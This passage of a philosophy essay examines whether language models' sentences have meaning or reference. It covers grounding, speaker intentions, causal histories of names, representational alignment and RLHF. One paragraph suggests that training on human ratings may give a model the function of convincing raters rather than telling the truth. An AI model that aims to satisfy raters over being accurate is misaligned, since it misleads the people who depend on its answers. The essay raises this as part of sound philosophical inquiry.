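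Müller accepts that these robots have the features critics of computationalism usually ask for, such as a body and a close link between perceiving and acting, but he asks to whom their communicative success is a "success". The programmers decided that agreement counts as success, and they chose the settings that bring it about. In his view, the robots model part of what communication does, but this doesn't amount to communicating, just as modelling lactation doesn't produce milk.

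The comparison with milk has the same weakness as Searle's. But the question "to whom?" is harder to answer, because the robots are no worse off if the hearer points to the wrong ball all day, whereas a hungry bird that misreads a call misses a meal.

A goal can come from outside and still belong to the one who has it. Breeders produced sheepdogs because they wanted animals that herd. A sheepdog without sheep may try to round up the children at a picnic, although nobody wants it to. The breeders' goal explains where the dog's goal came from, but the dog now has that goal as its own. So besides who gave a machine its goal, it matters whether the goal still guides the machine when nobody is steering it, and whether failure makes any difference to the machine. Steels's robots do fairly well on the first test, because they keep playing unaided, but badly on the second.

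Müller doesn't pursue the question further. He divides the grounding problem in two, as David Chalmers did with the problem of consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables a system to do, and he lists Steels's robots among the existing answers to it. The hard problem is to explain how anything physical gives rise to meaning at all. Müller holds that the experience of understanding is part of understanding, so the hard problem of meaning includes the hard problem of consciousness. He recommends working on the easy problem.

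This division between performance and experience leaves out much of what theories of content try to explain, including what makes a state about cherries rather than beads. Causal and functional theories offer answers to that question without first explaining consciousness. Müller's hard problem therefore seems to combine the problems of content and consciousness, and someone might solve one without the other.

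### "Bat" and "boot"

Engineers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. A model that learns from text alone has no camera or motors, so it seems to be in the position of someone with only a Chinese dictionary. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the sentences such models produce have no literal meaning, however useful they are. They argue from two premises: words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and language models don't have these intentions.

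Ambiguous words provide the clearest support for the first premise. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." In fact it is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

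A speaker's intentions also matter when no word is ambiguous. A listener can't tell from the words "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" who was wearing whose glasses. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, whose average height is 102 to 109 cm, but false if she is comparing him with people in general.

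Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker always has to latch on to some set of conventions for her words to mean anything, because any string of sounds could have had countless other meanings. For example, "boot" can mean the storage space at the back of a car in British English, while in Canadian English it means footwear. If Sita says, "There is something in the boot," her intention settles which variety she is speaking, but not on its own. In Toronto she can't use the sentence to talk about a car, because she has no reason to expect Canadians to understand her.

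Children speak well without having the concept of a convention, so the required intentions can't be elaborate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call them implicit. For example, Sita has one concept for bats the animals and another for bats used in sports. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", that is enough for her to have meant the animal.

They offer several reasons to think that models lack even this. Before a model processes a text, another program cuts it into tokens, which are common strings of letters and need not be words. The string "bat" then gets the same list of numbers, or vector, whether the text is about caves or cricket. Training teaches the model only which tokens are likely to follow others. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she thinks of the two places and remembers a subway route, whereas the model calculates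 which token probably comes next.

The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of the calculation. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that models learn to represent tokens in light of their context. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, notes that a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. So something inside a model probably separates the two kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could fairly answer that it separates two patterns of word use, not an animal from a piece of wood. But then the problem is the missing connection with bats and has little to do with ambiguity.

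They also assume what Müller wanted to explain. Sita's word gets its meaning from her concept, which already has content. Desire plays little part in this account, because an implicit intention is just a link from a thought to the words it produces. If a model had an inner state about the animal, and that state made it produce the word "bat", the model would nearly meet their requirement without wanting anything.

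*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives goals a larger role. It suggests that models arguably lack the stable intentions to convey something to an audience that an agent's broader goals would drive, and that their sentences might therefore have no determinate meaning. Müller suggested something similar about desire. But the survey distinguishes having such intentions from being able to refer, and allows that a model might refer without them.

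### Words with a history

Suppose ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the result. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses this example to ask whether a language model is more like the ants or more like Luke.

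Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false, but he can still refer to Peano because he picked up a name whose use in his community goes back to Peano. As in Kripke's example of Gödel and Schmidt, what the speaker knows doesn't settle whom he refers to. A model's training texts contain words with the same kind of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that its lack of experience with Peano, or with apples, doesn't prevent its words from referring to them.

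They don't claim to have shown that models refer to things. They leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, which might require an intention to use words as the community does. They think an implicit intention like a child's would be enough, but they don't settle whether models have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models lack this intention, and that Kripke required it of anyone who borrows a name.

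Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably accept that he refers to Peano. The example is good evidence that reference doesn't require perceiving things, but it is a poor test of whether reference requires desire, because Izzy evidently wants to get out. If he had never wanted anything, it would be much less clear that he meant anything by his messages.

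Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and drop intentions. On their view, a name that a system uses refers to the dominant source of the information that came with it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. If the boxer Muhammad Ali dominates the training texts, a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This objection again leaves out the effect of context. Their deeper objection is that effects don't in general represent their causes, the difficulty causal theories of content have always faced.

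A photocopy of a book is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think that a model's sentences may get their meaning in a similar way, because training makes the model sensitive to whether text is intelligible. In reply, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language that has the same sentences as English but quite different meanings. A model trained on it would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that the model isn't sensitive to meaning at all. But people would fail a similar test. If water were replaced by XYZ, a different chemical that looks and tastes the same, a drinker's brain would end up in much the same state, yet nobody infers from this that the word "water" is meaningless.

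Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks we should judge a model's sentences by theories of what words mean in a language, such as Gareth Evans's account of naming practices or Millikan's account of the functions of words, rather than by theories of mental content. On this view, words depend on a language that already exists, so a model's sentences can be meaningful even if nothing in the model has content of its own. Rhee likewise defends only a derivative kind of reference.

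This seems the most sensible view of the sentences themselves, since it would be strange if a correct train time became meaningless because a model had produced it. But the view doesn't contradict Müller, who never denied that the word "End" on a washing machine means something in English.

### Is the pattern of word use enough?

Some researchers think that meaning consists largely of relations among concepts, so a model could learn it from text without any contact with the things described. The best evidence for this comes from comparing systems that learned separately. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review many such comparisons in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, covering models of text, images and sound as well as recordings of brain activity. They find that things represented as similar in one system tend to be represented as similar in the others.

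In one experiment, researchers gave a program the similarities among a set of words, the similarities among a set of images, and a few correct word-image pairs. The program then matched two new words to two new images by choosing the pairing that best aligned the two sets of similarities. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83, where guessing would give 50%. Another team matched a vision model to a language model without any known pairs. Their method sorted 51.1% of the images in a standard test correctly, compared with 10% by guessing.

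These results weaken the argument from swapped interpretations. Swapping cherries for beads throughout a large vocabulary would usually disturb the pattern, since "cherry" appears with "plum" and "orchard", and "bead" with "necklace". But matching words to images only connects one set of representations with another. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that it is trivial to find some mapping between two sets of things, so a shared structure can help fix what a model's states are about only if the model also has the right causes and history. Ramidi and Scharp reject the idea that the common structure reveals a fundamental level of reality, and point out that it might only reflect the conditions under which people on Earth produced all the data.

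### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière look at how engineers train language models to find the causes and history that meaning requires. Like Shea, they hold that a state has meaning only if it carries information about something in the world and gained the function of doing so through evolution or learning.

They think text meets the first requirement indirectly. People write about what they see and do, so patterns in their writing carry information about the world. The chain from the world to the model is long, but most people also know about enriched uranium only through what others have said or written.

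The second requirement is harder to meet. When a model predicts the next token, success depends only on what the text says next, not on whether it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to a later stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People choose prompts, including factual questions with one right answer.
2. The model produces several answers to each prompt.
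3. People rank the answers by norms such as truthfulness and helpfulness.
4. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings.
5. Further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

At this stage success depends partly on facts about the world. If an inner state survives training because it carries information that leads to true answers, on this view it has the function of carrying that information. A false answer is then a failure by the standard of the model's own acquired function, as well as a disappointment to the user.

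One difficulty is that raters reward what they *believe* to be true. If they all think a poisonous berry is safe, training favours the answer that it is safe. The model's function might then be to convince raters, just as a desire that imitation cherries reliably satisfied might not be a desire for real cherries. The function probably varies by subject. It makes sense to say that training selected for truth where raters can check the facts, because the truth of the answers then explains how they ranked them, but it makes much less sense where they can't check.

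In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough by itself. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game developed inner states that track the position on the board and affect which moves the models produce. This is good evidence that prediction can lead a model to represent something it never receives as input. But the rules of the game and the list of moves completely determine the position, whereas sentences about Paris don't completely determine what the city is like.

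They also argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose devices recorded everything that millions of people saw, heard and did from birth, and a network learned to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still be predicting records of other people's lives. Attaching a language model to a separate system that moves a robot arm doesn't by itself give the model new powers of reference.

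Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer robotics models, including Google's Gemini Robotics and a series from the company Physical Intelligence, which learn from images, language, the positions of the robot's own parts and records of its movements. Some of their inner states persist because they help the robot bring about a particular result. When a gripper has to pick up a cherry, success depends on where the cherry is, whatever anyone says about it. These robots therefore have a better claim to states about things than a system that learns only from rankings.

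Not everyone agrees that any of this grounds a model's states. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) accepts that the kind of grounding that matters for language models is a direct connection with things in the world, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

### Getting round the problem

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue that language models bypass the grounding problem without solving it. People connected words to the world by seeing snow, gripping things and answering for what they said. Models then rely on those connections through the texts people wrote.

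The argument compares two routes from a question to an answer. A well-informed person who consults reliable texts arrives at a set of claims, *H*. A reader who interprets the model's output arrives at another set, *M*. The model's answer is sound if every claim in *M* is also in *H*:

*M* ⊆ *H*

Floridi and colleagues apply this to Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy that the airline's documents did not contain. A support chatbot for Klarna would also fail if it correctly answered a programming question, because the company's documents cover only customer service. The answer would be true but would still count as a failure because of what the company wanted the chatbot to do.

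Floridi and colleagues argue that only people are also connected to the world through experience. They deny that cameras provide this connection, since a digital image is itself a representation. But what the brain receives from the eye is also a pattern of signals. They could reply that the person experiences the scene and the machine doesn't. Their argument would then depend on consciousness and set a far higher standard than Floridi did in 2007, when he accepted that a wall-following device could ground its symbols.

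Floridi and colleagues' remarks about reward bear more directly on desire. When people give an answer a low rating, training changes the model's weights, but the model doesn't understand the rating as a reason and can't reflect on whether to accept it. They conclude that human feedback doesn't make the model a participant in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. That seems true, but a rat that presses a lever more often after getting water doesn't treat the water as a reason either. If meaning required understanding rewards as reasons, very few animals would have any, and a desire for water would not help them acquire meaning.

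### Whose goal is it?

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, the reader Wojciech Kryszak compared training a language model with tuning a PID controller, a simple device that keeps correcting a machine's errors, as cruise control does in a car. Engineers adjust both until a human judges that they behave well. The table sets this out for the systems discussed so far, with a hungry bird for comparison.

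| Learner | What counts as success | What set that standard | Does failure harm the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steels's robots | The hearer picks out the speaker's object | Programmers | No |
| Language model that predicts text | The next token is right | Engineers | No |
| Language model trained on human feedback | The answer matches what people rank highly | Engineers and raters | No |
| Robot trained on task success | The object ends up where it should | Engineers | Usually not |
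| Hungry bird | It finds food | Natural selection | Yes |

Kryszak is right about who judges during training. But as with the sheepdog, this concerns how the system got its goal, not whether the goal is now its own. A trained model keeps its weights after the rating ends, and its inner states go on working as they did even if nobody ranks its next answer.

It is less clear that what the model keeps is a goal. A heart also keeps doing what selection favoured it for, but it has a function and no goal. A model that answers one question and stops gives little sign of having more than a function. The case for a goal is stronger when a system works through a task in many steps, uses other software and tries something else when its first attempt fails. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call such a system an "agentic tool", which pursues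 goals with some independence while its objectives and limits remain grounded in human design and use.

The term fits a task that a user types in. The system pursues that goal only because the user asked, and it will pursue a different one for the next user, whereas a sheepdog still wants to herd when it meets a new person. Tendencies the model acquired in training, such as a tendency to answer accurately, stay the same from one user to the next. If these systems have any goals of their own, they are more likely to be tendencies like this than the tasks users give them.

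The last column of the table matters less for content than one might expect. On the theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on, a state can be wrong because of what training selected it for, even if no one suffers from the mistake. Nothing is at stake for a language model, which is a good reason to doubt that it desires anything. But this gives us reason to doubt that its states are about anything only if content requires desire, which is the claim in dispute.

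If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a computer can have meaningful internal states, and Müller was wrong to think that its symbols would always be meaningless to it. But their account leaves room for his more general premise that meaning comes only from earlier intentional states. People who already had beliefs and desires wrote the texts, chose the norms and ranked the answers, which counts as outside help under Floridi's condition. Robots that copied their own programs whenever they kept their batteries charged would be a better test. Someone would have to build the first ones, but that wouldn't in itself give the robots their goals, just as releasing rabbits on an island doesn't give the rabbits theirs.
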